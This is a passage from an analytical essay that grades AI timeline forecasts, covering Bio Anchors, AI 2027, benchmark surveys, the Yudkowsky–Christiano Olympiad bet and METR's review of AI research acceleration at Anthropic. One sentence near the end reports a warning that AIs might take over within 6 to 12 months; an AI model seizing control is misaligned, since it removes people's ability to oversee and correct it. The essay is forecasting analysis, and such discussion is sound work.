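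Legg's 2011 forecast was a probability distribution, so AGI's absence in any one year would not refute it. A log-normal curve that starts at the end of 2011, peaks in 2025 and has its mean in 2028 puts about 40% of its probability before the end of 2026. Legg therefore gave slightly better than even odds that AGI would not arrive by then. His main assumption, that developers would start training models on far more than a lifetime's data in the 2020s, was correct.

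### The Bio Anchors report card

Cotra published her inputs, and five years later John Crox compared them, along with Davidson's, with measurements by Epoch AI. Scott Alexander presents the comparison in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* By his account, Cotra and Davidson assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. They were close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. They ignored the possibility of longer training runs. Their main error was on algorithms, which they expected to become 30% more efficient each year. Efficiency actually tripled each year.

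To see what this does to a date, take a gap of twelve powers of ten, roughly the distance from GPT-3 to the middle of Cotra's anchors. If effective compute grows by a factor $g$ each year, closing the gap takes

$$\text{years} = \frac{12}{\log_{10} g}$$

which is about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Counted from 2020, the first gives 2042 and the second 2032.

The 3.6 may be a mistake, however, because Alexander gives the same number for the measured growth of physical computing power, excluding algorithmic progress. Crox's own post, *Takeoff speeds update*, gives growth of about 2.5-fold a year in Davidson's original model and 12-fold in Epoch's measurements. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 also imply about 2.5-fold. At 2.5-fold growth, the twelve powers of ten take 30 years, which leads to 2050, Cotra's published median. At 12-fold growth, they take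 11 years.

Crox's figures also show that two inputs to Davidson's model were too low, each by a factor of a little over two. The model's assumptions about spending and chips imply that physical training computation grows about 1.9-fold a year, while Epoch measured four- to fivefold growth. The model assumed that algorithms would improve 1.3-fold a year, but they improved threefold. The algorithms were "mostly" to blame only with Alexander's numbers.

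Caution explains only part of Cotra's low estimate for algorithmic progress. Her main source gave a halving time of 16 months, which she lengthened. Even the original figure implies a gain of only 1.7-fold a year, far below threefold. Alexander cites later research in which the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies tenfold with the difficulty of the task. The task in Cotra's source, matching a 2012 image classifier, was easy by then, and researchers had already found most of the savings in computation. Crox cautions that algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure than physical computation, so the threefold figure is less certain than the rest of the report card.

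#### Rerunning Davidson's model

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 when rerun with Epoch's numbers. Crox's post shows that Epoch's measured growth rates alone bring the forecast only partway to that date, moving full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034.

The rest came from Crox's assumption that the AI systems of late 2024, which he put at around 10²⁷ operations of effective compute, could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, effective compute must rise by a factor of 10⁶ to go from 1% automation to 100%. Placing 2.5% automation at 10²⁷ operations therefore lowers the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³². This change alone gives 2032, and the two changes together give late 2028. Crox then drew up three scenarios, with full automation in 2027–28 (central), 2026 (aggressive) and 2035 (conservative), and gave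 a mean of 2030.

He called the second change more debatable and thought anything from 1% to 10% was defensible. His aggressive scenario, which started from 10%, has little time left to come true. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks.

#### What the rerun vindicates

Alexander draws a mostly hopeful lesson from Cotra's 2020 model. He thinks its forecast would look prescient six years later if she had got one or two parameters right. He also thinks she was right to expect smooth, measurable progress.

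The corrected model's date of 2030 agrees with what many forecasters now believe, but it can't yet be checked against the outcome because advanced AI has not arrived. People also needed five years of data to know which input to correct. In 2020 the model gave less than a 10% chance that advanced AI would arrive by the date that was the median forecast when Alexander was writing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had complained that the model was overconfident because it treated the halving times for prices and algorithms as fixed numbers instead of distributions. A formal test of those numbers might have shown how much the result depended on them. nostalgebraist spotted the problem informally, remarking almost in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress was based on one paper about image classifiers.

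The model's structure was somewhat useful, because separate inputs let Crox find and fix the faults. But the date came from dividing a distance by a growth rate, and a straight line through effective compute would have worked as well. The biology hardly mattered, since Alexander reports that the estimates barely change if one keeps only the most plausible anchor. The episode is therefore better evidence for writing inputs down than for this particular way of combining them.

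Yudkowsky, one of Cotra's critics, said that 2050 was too late, and most forecasters now agree. But Alexander finds no sign, up to 2026, of the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected. The closest candidate is the jump in time horizons around 2024, when developers began to let models compute for longer before answering, though Alexander thinks the jump was too small to count.

### AI 2027 after its first year

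*AI 2027* made enough numerical predictions for people to start grading it within months. Its lead author, Kokotajlo, was already known for a 2021 scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like". *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of his *AI 2027* co-authors, praises the 2021 scenario highly and lists its misses. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, but the scenario had predicted mid-2024. AI beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2022, three years earlier than predicted. A predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda never happened. The record is impressive for a scenario written before ChatGPT, but it is a selected example, since few people go back to old scenarios that failed.

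Detailed scenarios are bound to get some details wrong. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that making a scenario more specific makes it less likely to be right, and that he and his co-authors wanted their story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. It found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging over categories gives 58% to 66%, while the 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group prefers to average over categories because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which it considers less informative about the pace of AI.

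The forecast date depends on which estimate of the pace of progress is used. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 58% of the scenario's pace, this would take 36 months and happen in April 2028, while at 84% it would take 25 months and happen in May 2027. The group itself calculates that a pace of 65% would put the takeover in late 2027, then moves the date to mid-2028 because it expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

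The predictions behind the average varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. The scenario had AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. The prediction of how much AI would speed up research got a very low mark. One of the graders explained in a comment at Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the group had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began, and much less because of slow growth afterwards.

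Time horizons are the nearest thing to a test of the underlying model. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Against the originally published curve, which contained a graphing error, the ratio was 0.66. The 1.04 result supports the model's starting growth rate but doesn't show whether doubling times are shortening. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a curve with shortening doublings and a plain exponential differ by less than a tenth after nine months, far less than METR's margin of error.

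### Forecasts of the next year or two

Forecasters have a longer record on benchmarks than on arrival dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 people surveyed around the start of 2025. Most had short timelines, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Quantity | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
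|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (1 = expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

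The survey's benchmark forecasts were mostly accurate, but respondents were helped by updates that the organisers made to the starting figures while the survey was running. The updates followed the release of results for OpenAI's o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 72%.

SWE-bench scores stopped at 81%, below the forecast of 88%. This puzzled Epoch AI, which doubted that faulty problems were the cause. OpenAI has since audited the benchmark and found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems that models often failed had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so 88% may have been higher than a model could legitimately score.

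The median revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, because the three companies' revenue had already reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would at most triple, which would have brought it to only $19.2 billion. It actually grew 4.8-fold. One participant, reviewing their own forecasts at Planned Obsolescence, found that they were also somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue.

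People who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later were about equally good at forecasting the next year's benchmark scores, with no statistically significant difference. This is the most useful result for the dispute between methods. Cotra, whose 2020 model had been badly wrong about algorithms, came third. Skill at forecasting benchmark scores a year ahead is evidently a poor guide to whose arrival date to believe, because people can agree on the scores and still disagree about how much they mean.

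Forecasters in 2022 did worse on AI benchmarks than those in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that year with 169 experts and superforecasters. On the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. However, both groups underestimated AI progress on the benchmarks, which were MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuaLITY (reading comprehension), according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The 2025 survey recruited mainly through an AI newsletter and social media, so its respondents may have done better because they already expected fast progress, not because forecasters had learned from earlier mistakes.

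Explicit trend extrapolation has also been too low at least once. In a late 2025 post, Redwood Research extended METR's trend to the end of 2026 and got a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours. When METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, its 50% horizon was already at least 16 hours and its 80% horizon about 4 hours. Part of the difference arose because METR's new set of tasks gave recent models longer horizons. In the same post, Redwood Research judged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had forecast too much progress when he expected AI to be writing 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025.

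### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky rarely gives numerical forecasts, so his bet with Paul Christiano is one of the few chances to check his accuracy. In late 2021 they were arguing about whether AI would advance smoothly, as Christiano expected, or with more sudden jumps. As an event on which they disagreed, they chose an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students.

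Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than 8%, and Yudkowsky more than 16%, to an AI built before the contest being able to win gold under its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. The stake was credibility. If observers had trusted the two men equally, the winner's weight would rise by the ratio of the probabilities they had given to the outcome:

$$\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 1.1$$

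Yudkowsky would get twice as much weight as Christiano if an AI won gold, and Christiano would get 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky if none did. A commenter thought a doubling was far too much for one contest that neither of them had studied closely. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much, since neither had thought about it carefully.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Math Olympiad. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's description of the conditions: two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, and proofs in ordinary language.

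It is less clear whether this met the terms of the bet. In a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market on the same question, Christiano said the bet should depend on an AI built before the contest. Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, an easier condition to meet. Commenters under the original post disagreed about whether the announcement counted, though one who thought it didn't still called it close to a win for Yudkowsky.

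Yudkowsky's forecast was closer, but at 16% he too thought the event unlikely, so the result surprised both men. Christiano had said at the time that most people working in deep learning would give a probability higher than 16%. Neither man derived his number from a trend or a model. The bet therefore slightly supports Yudkowsky's general picture of AI over Christiano's, but it offers no evidence about forecasting methods.

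### Simple and complex methods in other fields

Few AI forecasts can be checked so far, so it helps to look at fields where forecasters see results every month. *Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) reviewed 32 papers containing 97 comparisons between simple and complex methods. The simple method was more accurate or about as accurate in 81 of them. In the 25 papers that reported the size of the errors, complex methods had errors 27% larger on average.

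For causal methods, which are closest to structural models of AI, the simple version did as well or better in 19 of 23 comparisons. In one example, researchers used ten econometric models to forecast air passenger traffic one to three years ahead. Exponential smoothing, which extends a series by giving recent values more weight, used less information but had errors about 11% smaller than the average of those models.

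These figures count against structural models of AI less than they seem to. Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use the forecast can understand it, however many variables it contains. They count breaking a problem into parts as simple, and recommend it when forecasters have good information about each part and can predict the parts more easily than the whole. Much of Bio Anchors is simple by this definition, because spending, prices and algorithms are separate factors that a reader can multiply on paper. Green and Armstrong warn that errors in the parts can multiply too, as happened to Cotra, whose errors all went in the same direction. The AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters and uses a simulation to connect them, would meet this definition less easily.

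The review describes its own assessments as crude, because the papers it covers define simplicity differently, and it doesn't claim to include every relevant study. A larger problem for forecasting advanced AI is that nearly all the evidence concerns recurring events and quantities, such as elections, sales, traffic and economic indicators, often forecast only months ahead. A forecaster of monthly sales finds out quickly if a trend has changed and can correct for it. None of the comparisons involved a single event decades away, or a cause as disruptive as a technology that speeds up its own development. The case for structural models rests on that kind of change, and on Lucas's argument that a fitted equation can forecast well until such a change happens.

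One of the review's recommendations applies directly to extrapolators. When forecasters are unsure of a trend, gradually flattening it towards zero growth tends to improve accuracy. Erdil's forecast from Nvidia's revenue does something like this, while the *AI 2027* curve does the reverse. So far, revenue and time horizons have both grown faster than a flattened trend would have predicted.

### Why the score can't settle the argument

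Suppose the better of two methods gives each of a series of events a 60% chance, the worse one gives 40%, and the events do happen 60% of the time. Each resolved question then favours the better method by an average of

$$0.6 \log_2 \frac{0.6}{0.4} + 0.4 \log_2 \frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 0.12 \text{ bits}$$

Odds of 20 to 1 in its favour require 4.3 bits of evidence, or about 37 independent questions. The 2022 tournament had 38 questions, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that they covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and renewable energy as well as AI. Questions about AI are also far from independent. A single advance in training can raise scores on five benchmarks, so the 15 graded predictions from *AI 2027* provide far fewer than 15 independent tests.

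It is also hard to separate a method's accuracy from the skill of the forecaster using it. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario did well, but that may reflect his judgement more than any procedure another person could follow. *AI 2027* combined a trend, a model and its authors' own adjustments, so a score for the finished scenario can't show how much each contributed.

AI has not yet reached the milestones being forecast, so only forecasts that gave too early a date can have failed so far, and several have. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false a programmer's prediction, on which he offered to bet up to $100,000, that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. It marks as mostly false Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then. A forecast made in 2020 that gave a date of 2060 could not have failed yet, however poor its reasoning. Counting failures today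 would therefore favour whichever method gives later dates.

More of the early forecast dates will arrive soon. Redwood Research proposes the start of July 2027 as the deadline for Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI, and gives the forecast a 6% chance of being right. Legg gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028, and Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029.

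## How far new model results should move a forecast

Companies release new AI models every few weeks, and forecasters shorten or lengthen their timelines in response to evaluators' results. How far a forecast should move depends on how much more likely the result was under one hypothesis about AI progress than under another.

Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let $A$ be the hypothesis that AI progress has accelerated and $E$ a new result. Then

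$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(\text{not } A \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid \text{not } A)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a forecaster gives acceleration a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. A result that is five times as likely with acceleration as without it raises the odds to 5 to 4, or 56%. But the company may have tuned its model to the test, which would make a high score fairly likely either way. If that possibility cuts the ratio to 1.5, the odds rise only to 1.5 to 4, or 27%.

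An impressive result can have a likelihood ratio close to 1. For example, a company's models might have been gaining either 15 or 29 points a year on a capability index, with scores scattered around the trend with a standard deviation of 4 points. If a new model arrives six months after the last, the slow trend predicts a gain of 7.5 points and the fast one 14.5. A gain of 14.5 is 4.6 times as likely on the fast trend as on the slow one, but a gain of 11, which would still make headlines, is equally likely on both. If the new model arrives after only one month, even a score exactly on the fast trend is only 1.04 times as likely on that trend as on the slow one.

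A change in the chance that progress has accelerated can move a median forecast by years. Suppose that if progress has accelerated, a milestone has an 80% chance of arriving before 2028 and is certain to arrive before 2030. If progress hasn't accelerated, the milestone has a 10% chance of arriving before 2028, and that chance grows by 8 percentage points in each later year. With a 20% chance of acceleration, the median is mid-2031. With a 27% chance, it is in the third quarter of 2030, and with a 56% chance, it is February 2028. Raising the chance from 27% to 56% therefore moves the median about two and a half years earlier, even though the forecast for each scenario stays the same.

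### What different forecasters look for

People who extrapolate trends mostly want to know whether the slope has changed. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip argues that it matters little whether a model's true time horizon is 12 hours or 16. If the horizon doubles every four months, the difference is less than two months of progress. But if the doubling time shortens from four months to three, a threshold seven doublings away arrives seven months sooner.

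In response to METR's revised measurements, *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, raised its estimate of the growth rate from 3.3-fold a year to tenfold and took this as a sign that AGI might be about three years away. It also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. This second forecast can't be extrapolated from the slope because it depends on a theory of why the slope became steeper.

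A few scores above a trend line are not enough to show that the trend has changed. Epoch AI tests for acceleration by fitting several curves to the same scores: a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning models and others, a line with one break, and several curves that bend gradually. To decide whether to include a break, it uses the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each extra parameter a curve needs. If a break adds two parameters, its date and the new slope, the criterion favours including it only if it makes the data at least $n$ times as likely, where $n$ is the number of models. The trend that Anthropic fitted to its own models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had eight points, so a break would have had to make the data at least eight times as likely.

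Structural modellers are more interested in how much AI is already speeding up research. Suppose a modeller believed AI was speeding up research by a factor of 1.2 and learns that the factor is 1.7. The part above 1 rises from 0.2 to 0.7, which is 1.8 doublings. If that part doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo assumed for coding uplift, AI is nine months further along than the modeller thought. The modeller also has to forecast faster progress from now on, so the same result legitimately counts twice in the forecast.

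Forecasters who think AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet will barely change their forecasts when a new model does well. They expect benchmark scores to rise whether or not today's methods can lead to AGI, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. It is probably not exactly 1, because a missing idea ought to hold progress back somewhere. These forecasters can therefore reasonably ignore a single new model, but not the combined evidence from many. If each year of uninterrupted progress is only 80% as likely when an essential idea is missing, five such years reduce the probability that it is missing from 50% to about 25%.

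### Five revisions in nineteen months

The AI Futures Project has published its reasons each time it changed its forecasts, so readers can distinguish changes made in response to AI news from corrections to its model.

| Revision | Forecast | Change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, after *AI 2027* | Lifland's superhuman coder, simpler method | August 2027 to November 2029 | Corrections to the model and its code |
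| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | Three to five years later | New model, with less research speed-up before full automation |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's Automated Coder | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | New results, a new set of tasks and a lower threshold |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Lifland's Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2030 to 2027 | METR's investigation of Anthropic |

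These changes don't form a single series, because they involve different milestones and forecasters. Still, the two large delays came mainly from work on the model, while the large moves towards earlier dates came mainly from evidence about AI.

In its April revision, the AI Futures Project added new results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. It also switched to METR's enlarged set of tasks, which changed the measurements of models it already knew about. Partly for these reasons, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. If ten doublings remain and the pace stays constant, Kokotajlo's change brings the forecast forward by 15 months.

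Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a plain exponential, this brings the forecast forward another six months. This use of the result is less convincing, because the model's measured horizon already includes any better-than-expected performance on METR's tasks. Lowering the threshold as well is justified only if the model was more useful at real work than its horizon implied. That may have been his reason, since the group noted that coding agents had become far more useful and popular, but it's hard to tell from a general impression.

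In August, Lifland and colleagues changed their methods much more than their forecast dates, and reported feeling somewhat more confident. Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, gave a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. Less than three months later, all of them expected it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development.

The December 2025 delay and the November 2026 reversal both involve the same parameter, the research speed-up before full automation, which METR's report suggested was already large. The group had no direct measurement of it for either 2025 forecast, so it is not surprising that the first serious attempt to measure it moved the date so far.

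### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic had set a warning line at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it said publicly that it hadn't reached that line, but it was less certain in the private version of the same risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this figure more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

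The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters for a company's policy but should hardly affect a forecast, because nearly any hypothesis that makes one result likely also makes the other likely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

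#### What METR could see

METR worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. thezvi quotes METR's list of what the company provided, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training computation, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Two Anthropic researchers met with METR often and ran analyses for it. METR didn't ask to test the unreleased models and didn't get access to them, and Anthropic withheld a little information it considered too sensitive.

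METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic decided which non-public evidence METR could publish, but METR controlled its own conclusions. METR had the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, which they did. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers go faster.

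#### The steeper line

The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's chart, reproduced in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), shows the annual gain rising from about 15 points to about 29.

The estimate depends on models the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR identified three recent ones, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. METR placed each model on the graph at the date when most employees could use it. Several later points are high above the old line, which makes it harder to believe that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged pace. One could still argue that from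 the released models alone.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the construction of the index. The index puts easy and hard tasks on one scale, and placing the hard tasks further apart gives recent models more points for solving them. When METR changed its assumption about how difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A forecaster who takes 1.5 as the lowest plausible value is therefore too confident.

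METR's overall estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate also draws on interviews, surveys and the redacted evidence. The range around it, 1.3 to 3 times, covers the values that wouldn't have surprised METR and isn't a statistical interval. Not everyone on the team agreed with the central estimate. All of this concerns well-specified tasks, so a forecaster who accepts Naam's evidence that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening would expect a smaller acceleration in real work.

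#### How much of it is due to AI

METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training computation. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The new pace was 1.9 times the old one, so this guess implies a speed-up from AI of about $1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 1.72$. Lifland and colleagues used 1.7, which put AI's contribution five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

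The 80% is a subjective estimate, and readers can't check most of the reasoning behind it. One employee said that researchers used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code, and now try many more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the faster pace. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. If people were 12 times as productive and the company moved only twice as fast, most of their extra output must have been lost while they waited for experiments or pursued ideas that failed.

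METR found no bottleneck in computing, data or algorithms that seemed likely to stop progress within 12 months. It wasn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

A structural forecast depends more on why the pace doubled than on whether it doubled. If AI caused the doubling, better AI will presumably increase the pace further. If the cause was a larger training run or a new method, the pace may stay where it is or fall back.

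The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. According to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, he estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.4 after allowing for that jump. A rough check gives a similar result. Anthropic had put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above its earlier trend, and subtracting those points from a year's gain of 29 leaves about 23, a little over one and a half times the old rate. When Mythos appeared, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had already suggested that the jump might be a one-off and later models might return to a slower pace. It also suggested that Anthropic might be tuning its models to its internal benchmarks. The unreleased models are evidence against a full return to the old pace, but they don't rule out the tuning.

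*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR itself got a figure of 1.4 using a different method, which included other companies' models in the comparison. One explanation is that Anthropic was behind its rivals and caught up. Its progress had also been fairly slow for a period before late 2025, which would make any recovery look steeper.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, turned this into a specific rival explanation, which is that Anthropic may have gained the same benefit from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, only later. OpenAI's scores on Epoch's index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which developers train with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Nobody credited coding agents at the time, because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount, but a year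 later. If AI research had since become self-accelerating, one might expect the best scores across the industry to have sped up twice, but they have sped up only once.

Two figures given earlier support nostalgebraist's explanation. OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, yet its models gained 16.4 points a year on its internal index, close to the industry's usual pace. By the rule of thumb that five points equal one doubling of the time horizon, a rise from 15 to 29 points a year should cut the doubling time from four months to about two, but METR's November update, which covers public models, reported 3.6 months. Both comparisons are imperfect, because the indices differ and Anthropic's best models aren't public.

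The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the rise to greater inputs. METR's finding about training computation doesn't rule this out, because a company can also add researchers, data and computing power for experiments. In the AI Futures Model's growth equation, a one-time increase in research effort speeds up progress only temporarily. If AI accounted for 40% of the acceleration instead of 80%, its speed-up factor would be about 1.36 instead of 1.72, and less of the present pace would be self-reinforcing.

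The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the test scores were just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic left unredacted, not the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR said the redacted evidence had made it take the estimate of a doubling more seriously. Rodriguez also reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to test whether Anthropic had merely been catching up. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result, but his analysis convinced him of it.

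An outsider therefore has to treat METR's judgement as evidence. Suppose METR would conclude that AI is the main cause 90% of the time if that were true and 30% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then 3, which raises a 20% prior to 43%. A reader who thinks METR would reach that conclusion 60% of the time if it were false gets a ratio of 1.5, which raises the same prior to 27%. METR's staff hadn't expected substantial acceleration, so they weren't defending an earlier forecast, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates. However, nearly all its evidence came from Anthropic, and incomplete data can mislead careful evaluators. A ratio of about 3 seems more defensible than 10 or 1.

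### Whether the evidence was available earlier

Many forecasters besides Lifland changed their forecasts substantially within days. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong to expect AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Shlegeris now gives about a one in three chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year. Paul Christiano warned that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months.

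thezvi, who thought these revisions overdue, asked what the forecasters had expected a report from inside Anthropic to conclude, and whether their forecasts really depended on the exact points on the AECI graph. He had made his own large revision earlier and made only a small one in November. He also worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

A precise version of his complaint starts from the rule that a forecaster's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after seeing the evidence. Someone who is at 20%, and would go to 56% if METR confirmed the acceleration, can't consistently give confirmation more than a 36% chance, because the average would then exceed 20% even if they would drop to zero without confirmation. Anyone who thought METR would probably confirm the acceleration should already have raised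 their probability.

Some earlier evidence was less decisive than it looks now. In July, Kwa (2026) noted that Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was equally good, he inferred that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, though others at METR disagreed. But with the exponents in his February model, doubling researchers' output speeds up research by only 7% to 27%, roughly what Greenblatt expected.

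Forecasters also had good reason to discount Anthropic's surveys. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions poorly.

The more direct evidence came after the AI Futures Project's August forecast. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, and about 1.7 in its card for a Haiku model. Forecasters who trusted those numbers should have revised in the autumn and found 1.9 unremarkable. It was also reasonable to distrust a company's claims about itself weeks before it was due to sell shares to the public, and to wait for an outsider to look at the data. thezvi's criticism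 is therefore fair to people who believed Anthropic and still didn't change their forecasts, but less fair to those who were waiting for confirmation.

### Good updating or oversensitivity

Lifland's new date requires more than a doubled pace. If his earlier median for the Superhuman AI Researcher was mid-2030, about three and a half years away, covering the same distance twice as fast would take until the summer of 2028, and even three times as fast would take until the beginning of that year. To reach 2027, he also had to expect the pace to keep rising or decide that AI was closer to the milestone than he had thought. Raising the research speed-up in the AI Futures Model implies both, so the size of the revision comes from the model as well as from METR's data.

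The group published its forecast five days after METR's report. It warned that the modelling might contain errors but thought they were unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. The corrections that followed *AI 2027* are a reason for some caution.

One can also test whether a series of forecasts has moved too much. When somebody updates correctly, the squared changes in a probability $p$ add up, on average, to the fall in $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50% and zero once the outcome is known. In the spring of 2025, Lifland's simpler method gave about a 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. After the corrections it gave about 30%. In December 2025 his overall forecast for the similar Automated Coder gave roughly 10%. In November 2026 he thought that the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, which implies at least 50%. The sum is

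$$0.25^2 + 0.20^2 + 0.40^2 \approx 0.26$$

If a forecast starts at 55%, the squared changes in its probability should add up to about 0.25, on average, by the time the outcome is known. The forecaster's changes already add up to that much, but his probability is back near 50%, so $p(1-p)$ hasn't fallen.

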